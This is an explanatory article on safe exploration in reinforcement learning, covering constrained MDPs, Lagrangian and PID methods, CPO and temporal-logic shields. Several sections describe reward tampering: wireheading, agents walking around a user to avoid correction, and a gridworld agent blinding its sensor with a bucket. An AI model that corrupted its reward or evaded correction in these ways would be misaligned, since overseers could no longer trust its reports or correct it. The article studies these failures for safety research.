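# Safe exploration in reinforcement learning and whether it can rule out reward and sensor tampering

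## What are safe exploration and tampering actions?

In reinforcement learning, a computer program called the agent learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a number that scores the result, called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to increase it. Safe exploration means learning this way while keeping harmful actions within a stated limit, both during and after training. A tampering action corrupts the process that produces the reward, or the agent's own observations, so that the reward or the apparent state of the world is wrong. For example, a delivery robot fails at safe exploration if it hits a pedestrian while learning to steer, and it tampers if it feeds its location sensor a false position and collects the reward for arriving.

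### The reinforcement learning loop

The usual account of the reinforcement learning loop comes from the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* in the textbook by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto (2018). At each time step, the agent receives a description of the current situation, called the state, and chooses an action. One step later, the environment, which is everything outside the agent, returns a new state and a reward, which is a single number. The agent's policy gives the probability of choosing each action in each state. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, such as one game or one trip through a maze, and the agent learns by changing its policy to increase the expected return. Many algorithms also discount future rewards by multiplying a reward k steps away by γᵏ, where γ is between 0 and 1.

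A Markov decision process, or MDP, describes this loop mathematically. It has a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function T(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of reaching state s′ after action a in state s, a reward function R(s, a), and a rule for drawing the first state. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, so the state has to contain everything about the past that still matters. Real agents seldom see the whole state. A robot, for example, has camera images but no list of where every object is. When an agent receives only observations, which depend on the state but leave out some of it, the process is called a partially observable MDP.

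*Finite Markov Decision Processes* also makes an assumption that bears directly on tampering. Sutton and Barto treat whatever the agent can change at will as part of the agent, and everything else as its environment. They place the reward computation in the environment because it defines the agent's task and so "must be beyond its ability to change arbitrarily". Yet they grant that learning systems, natural and artificial, presumably compute rewards inside their own bodies. The boundary is a modelling convention that the physical hardware does not enforce.

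### Why trial and error is a safety problem

Exploration means taking actions that do not look best on current knowledge, in order to learn about them. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) pointed out that common exploration methods contain nothing to avoid danger. Epsilon-greedy exploration picks a random action with some small probability, and R-max treats untried actions as if they were good ones. In an Atari game the worst outcome is a lost life, but a robot helicopter that explores the same way may fly into the ground. More sophisticated exploration could be even worse, because an agent that follows a coherent bad plan for many steps can do more harm than one that acts at random.

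Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, traced the trouble to an assumption in the theory. Proofs that an exploration algorithm learns efficiently mostly require the MDP to be ergodic, which means that from any state some policy leads to any other. In an ergodic world the agent can recover from every mistake. A crashed helicopter does not fly home, so most physical systems fall outside the proofs. Moldovan and Abbeel's remedy was to keep only those policies that preserve a way back. Suppose somebody recalls the agent at a random time. A policy is δ-safe if there is a return policy for which

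Pr(the agent reaches its home state after the recall) ≥ δ.

The probability includes both chance in the environment and the agent's uncertainty about the transition function. The agent must use a single return policy for all the transition functions it considers possible, because it does not know which one is real and so could not choose among separate policies for each.

The definition is hard to apply directly because deciding whether any δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm settles every case quickly. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore used a stricter condition that is easier to check. They also built a small MDP in which a safe policy and an unsafe one take the same action in the same state. Because no list of forbidden states and actions could separate the two, they concluded that safety is a property of policies.

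Later work uses the term more broadly. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) asks for agents that respect safety constraints both in normal operation and "during the initial learning period". It lists several ways to interpret this: an ability to return to a safe state, a lower bound on the reward, or a separate side constraint. Its own test uses a side constraint. A robot that is not waterproof crosses an island to a goal, and at every step it receives its distance, in cells, from the nearest water. This distance must stay above zero from the start of training. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) still calls safe exploration a fundamental challenge, and presents an algorithm that enforces its constraints simultaneously on a sample of plausible models of the environment.

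In the island example, somebody decided in advance that water was bad and supplied a gauge for it. Such foresight has limits. Amodei and colleagues noted that hard-coded rules, such as making a helicopter climb whenever it gets too near the ground, work well when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them ahead of time.

### Intended reward, observed reward and the channel between them

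A plain MDP has one reward function. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, split it in two. The intended reward (their "true reward") is the score the designer wants the agent to maximise, and the agent may never see it. The observed reward is the number that reaches the learning algorithm. A corruption function C connects them, so that in state s

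observed reward(s) = C_s(intended reward(s)).

In a healthy state, C_s leaves the reward unchanged. In the paper's example of an unhealthy state, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, so C_s turns every intended reward into the maximum. This is harder to deal with than noise because an algorithm can average noise away over many trials, but the sensor gives the same wrong reading every time the robot is in the shower.

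Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, apply the same distinction to a single policy update. J_R(π) is the expected return of policy π in observed reward, and J_R*(π) is its expected return in intended reward. An update from π to π′ induces reward hacking if it raises the observed return but lowers the intended return, so that J_R(π′) > J_R(π) while J_R*(π′) < J_R*(π). Checking this requires knowing the intended reward, so in practice only an experimenter with a simulator can do it.

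The reward channel is everything that lies between the state of the world and the observed reward. Amodei and colleagues use an office-cleaning robot as their standing example, and for a robot that earns reward for seeing no mess the channel might run as follows:

1. The floor is clean or dirty. This is part of the state.
2. Light from the floor reaches a camera, which produces an image.
3. Reward code turns the image into a number. The code may be a few handwritten lines, or a model that engineers trained on people's ratings.
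4. The number passes through memory and wires to the learning algorithm.
5. People watch the robot, perhaps through the same camera, and send ratings or corrections that change the reward code.

The robot's sensors and whatever else produces its reward are physical equipment, or people, in the world where the robot acts. For example, the robot can shut its eyes so that it sees no mess. Even an abstract reward like the score in a board game has to come from some sensor or set of transistors, as Amodei and colleagues noted, and an agent with a broad enough range of actions could in principle tamper with them.

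In standard simulators, the agent cannot tamper with the reward because it passes directly to the learning algorithm. *REALab* (2020) describes a simulation platform that instead passes feedback through registers, which are objects in the simulated world that store values. The agent can corrupt these values by pushing or throwing a block.

### The kinds of tampering

In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Everitt, Hutter and colleagues sort tampering by which part of the channel the agent corrupts.

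Reward function tampering changes the rule that converts information into reward. The most direct form is wireheading, in which the agent rewrites the reward code or its output. For example, some versions of Super Mario contain a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code through the right sequence of moves, and a capable agent could use it to set its own score. Reward function tampering also includes feedback tampering, in which the agent influences the people who give feedback. Engineers often train reward code on human judgements, so an agent that manipulates or dodges those judgements indirectly changes the reward function.

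A gridworld (a toy environment of square cells) in the 2021 paper illustrates this. The agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designer wants diamonds, but the reward code wrongly rewards rocks at first. Passing the tile where the user stands corrects the code. Two other tiles flip the rewards for rocks and for diamonds between −1 and +1. The agent tampers if it walks around the user to avoid correction or steps on the tiles that flip the rewards.

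Input tampering leaves the reward code unchanged but falsifies the information that goes into it. In one hypothetical case, a self-driving car finds a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to be at its destination, so it stops driving. An agent changes its inputs every time it turns its head, so Everitt and colleagues count a change as tampering only when the agent alters the relation between its observations and the facts relevant to the task beyond the range the designer intended. Holding a picture in front of the camera counts, even though the camera still works and shows whatever is in front of it.

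Both definitions depend on what the designer intended. As the 2021 paper explains for reward functions, this means that a standard MDP does not determine whether an action is tampering. Someone must also specify which part of the environment counts as the reward function and under what conditions it is supposed to work. A safe exploration method that receives only states, actions and transitions cannot infer this.

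### Tampering and badly written rewards

In the boat race, another of Leike and colleagues' environments, the agent earns 3 points each time it enters an arrow tile in the direction of the arrow. The designer wants the agent to complete laps of the track, but it can earn just as much by stepping back and forth on one arrow tile. The sensors are accurate and the code computes exactly what the designer wrote, but the designer wrote the wrong rule. Everitt and colleagues call this gaming the reward and exclude it from their definition of tampering.

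Other papers classify these cases differently. The 2017 paper by Everitt and colleagues treats a boat-racing exploit, the shower and wireheading all as reward corruption. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) separates flawed reward signals from environments with too few constraints, where the agent gets round the task through a glitch, but notes that the boundary is fuzzy because rewards and environment together specify the task. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) puts reward tampering in the same category as rewriting software tests and exploiting logs, separate from tricks such as padding an answer to please a reward model. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (2026) uses the narrower definition, reserving "reward and measurement tampering" for exploitation of the feedback channel. It also notes that agents which modify their own harness, the software that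 surrounds the model, keep those modifications, so one act of tampering can carry over into every later round.

The narrow usage is more helpful here because the problems need different fixes. A designer can fix the boat race by rewarding laps. But a better reward formula does not by itself stop an agent that can overwrite the formula, and it helps against false inputs only if it includes a way to detect them.

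### The tomato-watering gridworld

Leike and colleagues also built a very small example of input tampering. The agent moves one cell at a time around a garden, for at most 100 steps, and waters a tomato by walking onto its tile. At every step each watered tomato has a 3% chance of drying out, so the agent has to keep going round. Its reward at each step is the number of tomatoes that look watered. One cell holds a bucket, and an agent that enters this cell gets the bucket over its head and sees every tomato as watered, though the tomatoes do not change. In the story, the designer did not plan for the bucket. A performance function hidden from the agent counts the tomatoes that really are watered.

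An agent that stays in the bucket collects the maximum observed reward at every step. Meanwhile, an untended tomato that starts out watered has about an even chance of drying out within 23 steps (0.97²³ ≈ 0.50), and only about one in twenty is still watered by step 100. The reward code counts correctly throughout, but its input falsely shows every tomato as watered.

Leike and colleagues pointed out that, to the agent, the bucket could just as well be an ingenious solution, like turning on a sprinkler that waters all the tomatoes at once. Everitt and colleagues proved a theorem to the same effect in a 2017 paper. For any world with intended rewards between 0 and 1, there is a mirror world in which each intended reward r becomes 1 − r and the corruption function changes to cancel the swap. The agent observes the same rewards in both worlds and so behaves identically, but its two intended returns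 over t steps add up to t, so it cannot do well in both. Every policy therefore has a worst-case regret (its shortfall against an agent that knows which world it is in) at least half that of the worst policy. The result assumes that any reward function and any corruption are possible. Designers usually know more than that, but the extra knowledge has to come from somewhere other than the observed reward.

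Researchers still use the garden. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) put language models into it, and Opryshko and colleagues use it to test their learning algorithm.

### Who marks tampering as unsafe?

Safe exploration methods use information besides the reward, but it is usually about a danger that someone has already identified. A constrained MDP, which limits how much harm a policy may do, needs a cost signal that counts violations. A shield, which blocks unsafe actions, needs a formal specification of "unsafe". A safety layer, which corrects a proposed action before the agent takes it, needs a constraint to check the action against.

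Tampering may have been left out of these inputs because of how researchers divided up the field. Amodei and colleagues classed safe exploration as a problem where the designer has the right objective but the agent has too little good data, and reward hacking as a problem where the objective itself is wrong. The gridworlds follow the same division, with the observed reward matching the intended reward on the island with the water but not in the tomato garden.

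The designers supplied the distance to the water on the island, but no information about the bucket in the garden, because nobody had thought of it. Stepping into the bucket is unlabelled tampering, meaning tampering that no cost function, specification or human label marks as a violation before the agent does it. Every safe exploration method depends on someone to specify what counts as unsafe, which leaves open who would do this for tampering.

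## How do constrained Markov decision processes limit an agent?

A constrained Markov decision process gives the agent a reward and a cost at every step. The cost measures harm, so a collision might have a cost of 1 and everything else a cost of 0. The agent maximises its expected return, but only among policies whose expected total cost stays within a budget. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei) proposed this as the standard formalism for safe exploration.

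### The formal problem

Take an ordinary MDP and add a cost function C(s, a) and a budget d. Each policy π then has an expected return J_R(π) and an expected total cost

J_C(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ C(sₜ, aₜ) ],

and the problem is to

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d.

A policy that meets the condition is called feasible. If there are several kinds of harm, each has its own cost function and budget, and a feasible policy stays within all the budgets. When the MDP is finite and the designer knows its transition function, linear programming finds the best feasible policy, as Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) note in *Constrained Policy Optimization*. A learning agent does not know the transition function, so it needs other methods.

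A designer could instead subtract a fixed penalty for harm from the reward. Ray and colleagues object that nobody can tell before training how safe a given penalty will make the agent. Achiam and colleagues had this problem with a simulated four-legged robot that earned reward for running in a wide circle and incurred cost for leaving a narrower safe zone. With a penalty of 1 per unit of cost, the robot incurred very high costs, and with a penalty of 5, it never learned to earn any reward.

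### Two routes and a price

Suppose a delivery robot can take a fast route, with return 10 and cost 3, or a careful route, with return 6 and cost 1. Its expected cost must not exceed a budget of 2. If the robot takes the fast route with probability p, its expected return is 6 + 4p and its expected cost is 1 + 2p. The expected cost reaches 2 at p = ½, so the best policy is to choose each route with probability ½, which gives an expected return of 8.

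Constraints often make randomness worthwhile in this way. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* proves that with M constraints, some optimal policy needs at most M more actions than a policy with no randomness. The robot has one constraint and needs one extra action, where the routes split.

To find such a policy by learning, algorithms turn the budget into a price. The Lagrangian is

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ (J_C(π) − d),

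where the Lagrange multiplier λ ≥ 0 is the price per unit of cost. The constrained problem is the same as max over π of min over λ of L(π, λ). If a policy is over budget, a large enough λ makes L as low as one likes, so the outer maximisation rejects that policy. If it is within budget, the lowest value of L is simply J_R(π), at λ = 0.

Algorithms use the opposite order, min over λ of max over π. With λ fixed, the inner problem is ordinary reinforcement learning with reward R − λC. Swapping the order can change the optimal value, but Altman proved in *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria* that the two values are equal under appropriate conditions.

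L is 10 − 3λ + 2λ = 10 − λ for the fast route and 6 − λ + 2λ = 6 + λ for the careful one. The larger of these is smallest at λ = 2, where both equal 8. At this value, raising the budget by half a unit would increase the return by one unit. If λ is fixed, the robot always prefers the fast route when λ is below 2 and the careful route when it is above 2, so a small change in a fixed penalty near 2 can switch the robot from one route to the other.

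The usual algorithm finds the price by trial and error:

1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes and record the rewards and costs.
2. Average the total costs to estimate J_C.
3. Set λ to max(0, λ + η(J_C − d)), where η is a step size. The price goes up if the policy is over budget and down if it is under.
4. Improve the policy on the reward R − λC, and return to step 1.

Suppose λ starts at 0, η is 0.3, and the robot always learns the best route for the current λ before the next batch. It first takes the fast route, which is over budget by 1, so λ rises by 0.3 per batch. After seven batches λ is 2.1, and the careful route scores higher, 3.9 to 3.7. That route is under budget by 1, so λ falls to 1.8 and the fast route scores higher again. The robot then keeps alternating between the two routes.

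Its average cost over many batches approaches 2, as it should. But the first seven batches were all over budget, and no batch used the fair coin. Someone who stops training at an arbitrary point gets either a robot that always takes the careful route or one that always exceeds the budget.

Fixed reward weights do not always ensure that an agent learns to satisfy its constraints. In *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) describe an agent that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the remaining time as possible in a third. No fixed weighting of the three rewards ensures that it learns to do this. They proved that, under standard assumptions, an agent that keeps adjusting its multipliers (the weights on the constraints) satisfies the constraints in the long run and comes close to the best return,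 although its policy need not converge to an optimal one. To address this, they make the multipliers part of the state and keep updating them after training.

### Steadier prices

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, explained the swings with control theory. Step 3 adds up past excesses, which engineers call integral control, and a running sum reacts late. The price keeps rising for as long as the cost is over budget, even if the cost is already falling, and so it ends up too high. Stooke and colleagues replaced the update with

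λ = max(0, K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D ∂).

Here Δ = J_C − d is the current excess, I is the running sum of excesses (never below zero), and ∂ is the rise in cost since the last update, or zero if the cost fell. The designer chooses the weights K_P, K_I and K_D. The proportional term K_P Δ responds immediately and damps the oscillations. The derivative term K_D ∂ raises the penalty while the cost is rising, even if the cost is still within the limit, which can prevent an overshoot. The integral term K_I I removes any excess that would otherwise remain at the end. In simulated robots, a large K_I alone also suppressed the oscillations, but the penalty then jumped between extremes and the robots earned less reward.

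The right multiplier depends on the units of reward. If every reward in the route example were ten times larger, the multiplier would have to reach 20, and weights tuned for the original rewards would adjust it too slowly. Stooke and colleagues compensated by rescaling the influence of cost on each policy update to match that of reward.

*How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (Cheng, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) attributes this instability to poor cost estimates early in training and the irregular shape of the Lagrangian as a function of the action. It adds a quadratic term that smooths the Lagrangian near the budget without changing the optimal policy. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey, 2025) gives the agent a small bonus for staying within budget, which gradually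 becomes a penalty as the agent crosses the limit. Both changes make training steadier, but policies can still exceed the budget during training.

### Limiting every update

Constrained policy optimisation (CPO), the algorithm of Achiam and colleagues, aims to keep every policy during training close to the budget. It solves a small constrained problem at each update. Using data from the current policy π_k, it estimates the cost advantage A_C(s, a), which is how much more total cost follows from action a than from the policy's usual behaviour in state s. It then looks for the new policy that improves the reward most, subject to two conditions. The predicted cost must stay within budget,

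J_C(π_k) + E[A_C(s, a)] / (1 − γ) ≤ d,

and the action probabilities may move only a small distance δ from the old ones, by a standard measure called KL divergence. The limit on distance matters because the prediction uses states that the old policy visited. It becomes unreliable once the new policy goes elsewhere.

Achiam and colleagues proved that the new policy then satisfies

J_C(π_{k+1}) ≤ d + √(2δ) γ ε / (1 − γ)²,

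where ε is the size of the new policy's largest expected cost advantage in any state. This worst case can be very loose. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the second term is about 1,400 times ε.

The actual algorithm also relies on approximations, and its policy can exceed the cost budget. If no small update would bring the policy back within budget, the algorithm takes a recovery step that lowers cost and ignores reward. For a margin of safety, Achiam and colleagues added to the cost a learned estimate of how likely the agent is to enter an unsafe state soon.

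In their experiments, CPO held the cost close to the limit. An ordinary multiplier method kept the four-legged robot roughly within the limit until about iteration 350, when the robot learned to run and its cost rose sharply. Ray and colleagues later found that CPO performed poorly compared with multiplier methods on their new suite of robot tasks. *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Achiam, 2021) presents this result as the reason for turning to the PID multiplier.

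### Showing the agent its remaining budget

An average can hide a lot. The robot that tosses a coin is within budget, yet half of its deliveries cost 3. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, apply the budget to each run by adding the amount left to the state. This amount, z, starts at d, and without discounting it simply falls by the cost of each step:

z_{t+1} = z_t − C(s_t, a_t).

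While z is at least zero, the agent receives its ordinary reward. Once z drops below zero, it receives a large penalty at every step instead. Any standard learning algorithm can train on this modified environment. If the penalty were infinite, an optimal policy that avoided it would stay within budget with probability one; in practice the designer picks a large finite one. The fast route would leave z at −1, so the robot would always take the careful route and get a return of 6.

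An agent that can see z can also take more risks when it has plenty of budget left. When Sootla and colleagues trained agents to balance a double pendulum, CPO and a multiplier method met the budget on average, but did so by favouring the task from some starting positions and safety from others. When the experimenters kept the penalty but hid z, the agent left much of its budget unused and did worse at the task. On a harder navigation task, a few runs of the full method still went over budget.

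### What each constraint allows on a single run

*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists seven common ways to write the constraint. The route example shows the main differences between them. The table is for a robot whose costs come in separate steps of 1.

| Constraint | Condition | What one run may do | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
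| Expected cost | Average total cost is at most 2 | Cost any amount, if cheaper runs make up for it | Fast route on half of runs, return 8 |
| Chance | At most 10% of runs cost more than 2 | Exceed 2 by any amount, if such runs are rare enough | Fast route on 10% of runs, return 6.4 |
| Tail risk | The costliest 10% of runs average at most 2 | Exceed 2, if the rest of that tenth makes up for it | Fast route on 5% of runs, return 6.2 |
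| Total cost on every run | Total cost is at most 2 with probability one | Cost up to 2 | Careful route, return 6 |
| Per step | No step costs more than 1 | Reach any total in small amounts | Fast route, return 10 |
| Zero violation | Total cost is 0 with probability one | Incur no cost at all | Neither route |

An expected-cost budget puts some limit on how often bad runs occur. Costs are never negative here, so if they average 2, at most one run in ten can cost 20 or more. For constraints that count steps in unsafe states, Wachi and colleagues show that the probability of ever entering an unsafe state is at most the expected number of unsafe steps. A designer who wants to keep that probability at or below 10% can therefore set a budget of 0.1 expected unsafe steps, though this also rules out some acceptable policies.

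Per-step limits suit constraints such as speed limits, where each moment matters separately. They are poorly suited to wear or exposure, because small costs can accumulate without ever violating the limit. The survey also covers a weaker version that limits only the expected cost of each step, so a step may exceed the limit on a particular run.

The same method can handle several of these constraints. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) adds the accumulated cost to the state and penalises runs that go over budget. An infinite penalty applies the budget limit to every run, and other penalty rules give tail-risk constraints.

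All of these conditions rely on the same cost function. Ray and colleagues discuss the criticism that constraints only move the problem of specifying what people want from the reward function to the cost function, where a mistake can also make an agent unsafe. They reply that an agent can learn a cost function from people by the same methods as a reward function, and that a rule against hitting humans applies whatever the robot is building. This reply is reasonable for familiar harms like collisions, but it helps less with harms that nobody foresaw, like the bucket in the tomato garden.

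### During training and at the end

The ordinary multiplier method guarantees that the policy stays within budget only at convergence, as Achiam and colleagues point out. Stooke and colleagues note that the convergence proofs assume the multiplier changes more slowly than the policy, so the policy may go over budget for many updates before the multiplier takes full effect. The remaining-budget method does not address violations during training either. Neither method needs a safe policy to start from.

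CPO's guarantee covers each update, but it depends on a starting policy that already satisfies the constraints. Sootla and colleagues list an initial safe policy among the strong assumptions that some methods make. An untrained policy is sometimes safe enough, as with the four-legged robot, which satisfied its constraint at first because it could not yet run. A designer cannot rely on this when an agent's first clumsy movements are dangerous.

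A more recent result handles both safe and unsafe starts. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, choose each update to be as close as possible to the one that improves reward fastest, while limiting how quickly the policy may approach its safety limit. Let v_t be the policy's excess over that limit after t updates. The excess can be an amount of expected cost or, for a chance constraint, a probability of failure. With a constant step size h and a setting α, they show that with high probability

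v_t ≤ (1 − αh)ᵗ v₀ + (1 − (1 − αh)ᵗ) c̄

throughout training. The term c̄ reflects bias and sampling error in the estimates, and collecting more episodes per update reduces the sampling error. If the first policy is safe, the excess never rises above c̄. If it is unsafe, the initial excess shrinks geometrically towards that level. A designer who needs the original limit to hold can tighten it by c̄ in advance.

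The guarantee holds only if the rewards and costs change smoothly enough with the policy and every update has a solution, and the stated confidence falls as the number of updates grows. Mestres and colleagues trained policies in simulation and then ran them on a humanoid robot and a small drone without further training, but they acknowledge that their implementation did not meet all the theory's assumptions. The bound applies to averages and probabilities for each policy, so individual training runs can exceed an expected-cost budget even if every policy in training is within it.

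### Budgets of zero

Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, argue that no amount of catastrophic failure is acceptable, so they set the budget to zero. Because cost can never fall below zero, the multiplier update used in older methods can then raise the penalty but never lower it. Wagner and colleagues report that in practice, multiplier methods tend to end up either unsafe or too cautious to finish the task.

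CPO has a different problem, which a tiny MDP illustrates. To earn reward, the agent has to enter a second state, where one action is safe and the other has a cost. An untrained agent sometimes picks the costly action. CPO's recovery step lowers cost as fast as it can, so it never makes the agent more likely to enter the second state, even though the agent could learn to act safely there. The final policy has no cost but a needlessly low return.

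SB-TRPO computes the largest cost reduction available within a small distance of the current policy, requires each update to achieve only a fraction β of it, and uses the remaining freedom to improve reward. Setting β = 1 recovers CPO. Wagner and colleagues proved that, for β below 1, the exact version converges in finite MDPs to the lowest possible cost and the best return available at that cost. The version for neural networks has only local guarantees that a small enough step lowers cost and, if the two goals do not conflict too much, does not lower reward. The method is meant to make the finished policy safe. Wagner and colleagues assume that training takes place in a simulator or another controlled setting, and they leave safe exploration out of scope.

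Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, drop the budget and instead make each violation reduce the rewards from that step onward. A step with cost C multiplies its own reward and all later rewards by e^(−kC), where k sets the severity. If k is 1, a cost of 1 reduces them to about 37% of their value. They show that this corresponds to a survival constraint, which requires an imaginary process to last until a random stopping time with at least a given probability, when each violation has some chance of ending it.

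A simulated human body with 90 muscles learned to walk using the method. In this task, excessive joint torque or impact with the ground is a sign of a bad gait, so it makes little sense to let the agent save up an allowance for it. The resulting walk was as realistic as one produced by an established method, and it reached its best match to human gait after 21 million simulation steps instead of 90 million.

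However, the survival probability does not generally limit the total harm. Once a run has lost nearly all its weight, further violations make almost no difference, and Milosevic and colleagues show that expected cost can grow without limit while the survival probability stays the same. Nothing checks the trained policy's individual actions either, so there is no hard guarantee about any of them. Shields and safety filters try to provide one by overriding unsafe actions as the agent proposes them.

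## How do shields built from temporal-logic specifications block actions?

A shield checks an agent's actions against a formal specification and blocks those that could lead to a violation. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) adapted the technique to reinforcement learning from the control of other automatic systems. They wanted the specification to hold at every step of training, however slowly the agent learns, while leaving the agent free to take any action that does not risk a violation. An algorithm computes the shield before training from the specification and a model of the environment, so the learning algorithm does not have to discover by trial which actions are harmful, as it does with a cost budget.

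### Writing down what is unsafe

Most specifications for shields are formulas of linear temporal logic (LTL), which describes how things may change over time. Formulas combine basic facts, such as "methane is present", using ordinary connectives (¬ for "not", ∨ for "or", → for "if … then"). A labelling function gives the facts that hold in each state. LTL also has operators for time. Xφ means that the formula φ holds at the next step, Gφ that it holds now and at every later step, and Fφ that it holds now or at some later step.

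Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, use the example of a pump that keeps a mine from flooding but could ignite methane. One of its rules is

G(methane → X ¬pump),

which means that whenever there is methane, the pump is off at the next step. For a robot that delivers parcels to a carpeted room, a designer might write

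G(mud → G ¬carpet) and F delivered.

The left formula means that once the robot has been in mud, it never enters the carpeted room. The right one means that the robot eventually delivers the parcel.

Shields typically enforce safety properties, which require that something bad never happens. The pump rule and the mud rule are both safety properties. Every violation of a safety property shows up in a finite stretch of behaviour. If a muddy robot rolls onto the carpet, for example, nothing it does later can undo the violation. F delivered is a liveness property, which requires something good to happen eventually. No finite stretch of behaviour can prove a violation, because the parcel might still arrive. Adding a deadline turns it into a safety property. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a drone that must reach its target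 within 30 minutes.

### Building the shield

Suppose the delivery robot moves along a strip of five grid cells:

| Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mud | Plain floor | Polished floor | Polished floor | Carpet |

The agent starts clean in cell 2, and at each step it can go left, go right or stay. On polished floor, it may slide one cell to the right whichever action it chooses. The specification is G(mud → G ¬carpet), which means that once the agent has been in mud, it must never be on carpet. Constructing the shield takes five steps.

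1. Translate the formula into an automaton, a simple machine that reads the labels at each step and remembers only what the formula needs. This one has three states: clean, muddy and violated. It moves from clean to muddy when it reads "mud", and from muddy to violated when it reads "carpet".
2. Combine the automaton with the model of the environment. Each state of this product is a cell together with a state of the automaton, so being clean in cell 2 and being muddy in cell 2 are different states. The only unsafe state is the one where a muddy robot has reached cell 5.
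3. Work backwards from the unsafe state, treating every slide as the move of an opponent. A state is dangerous if, whatever the robot does, the opponent can bring it to an unsafe or dangerous state. The first round marks a muddy robot in cell 4 as dangerous, and the second marks a muddy robot in cell 3. The third round finds nothing new, because a muddy robot in cell 2 can simply stay there.
4. Keep the states that are neither unsafe nor dangerous. They form the winning region, from which the robot can stay safe forever whatever the environment does.
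5. In each state of the winning region, permit exactly those actions that are certain to lead to another state in the region.

In the winning region, the finished shield blocks only one action: moving right from cell 2 when the robot is muddy. A clean robot can make the same move. After the blocked move, a muddy robot could no longer be sure of avoiding the carpet, although the move itself would not violate the specification because the carpet is still two cells further on. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car heading for a cliff, which has to brake long before the edge.

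The backward search takes time proportional to the size of the product, and the model can leave out anything that does not affect safety, such as the temperature or the location of the goal. Könighofer and colleagues report that the best methods can handle billions of states, but realistic environments may have far more.

This shield also lets a clean robot step left into the mud, after which it can never deliver its parcel without breaking the rule. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Jansen and colleagues, 2023) therefore uses specifications that name states to reach as well as states to avoid. A shield built from such a specification would also block the step into the mud. The shield cannot make the robot head for the carpet, but the paper proves that an agent that keeps trying every permitted action reaches the goal with probability one.

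### Before or after the agent's choice

A pre-shield gives the agent a list of permitted actions. Some common learning algorithms have versions that accept such a list, and the agent then learns as usual with fewer options. A post-shield lets the agent choose freely and replaces the choice if it is unsafe. This works with any learning algorithm, but it can distort what the agent learns. If a muddy robot in cell 2 chooses to go right and the shield makes it stay, the algorithm may credit going right with the reward for staying.

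Könighofer and colleagues recommend crediting the reward to the action the agent actually carried out. They also suggest substituting an action similar to the agent's choice, or its second choice, because replacements can slow exploration. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents a software library that lets the user choose whether the replacement is a fixed action such as braking, the least risky action, or the safe action with the highest predicted return.

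If the shield's rules stay fixed, the shield and the environment together form another MDP, so an algorithm that converges on MDPs still converges. Shielding often speeds up learning because the agent spends no time on unsafe actions. It can also slow learning, because experience of unsafe states may help an agent learn its task.

Könighofer and colleagues tested a pre-shield on a simulated drone that had to deliver a package in a grid without hitting buildings or a second drone. To build the shield, they assumed the second drone was trying to cause a collision. Over five runs, the shielded agent never violated the specification and learned the task much faster than an unshielded agent. The unshielded agent eventually earned a similar reward, but only after many collisions.

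### Accepting a small risk

These shields give an absolute guarantee, but they treat a one-in-a-million accident the same as a likely one. This can leave the agent with few permitted actions, or none. A probabilistic shield instead permits actions whose risk is low enough. It calculates this risk over a fixed number of steps, h, because even a very unlikely event may become almost certain over an unlimited time.

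Let x_h(s) be the lowest probability of reaching an unsafe state from s within h steps. It is 1 if s is already unsafe. For any other state, x_0(s) = 0 and

x_h(s) = min over a of Σ T(s′ | s, a) x_{h−1}(s′),

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. The risk of a particular action a is the same sum without the minimum. The shield permits a if this risk is at most a threshold ε. If every action is too risky, Pranger and Könighofer's library permits only the least risky ones.

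Suppose the robot slides with probability 0.1 at each step on polished floor, h is 3 and ε is 0.05. If a muddy robot goes right from cell 2 to cell 3, it has two steps left in which it could slide. Even if it turns back at once, two slides in a row would take it to the carpet, with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. This is below the threshold of 0.05, so the probabilistic shield permits the move that the absolute shield blocked.

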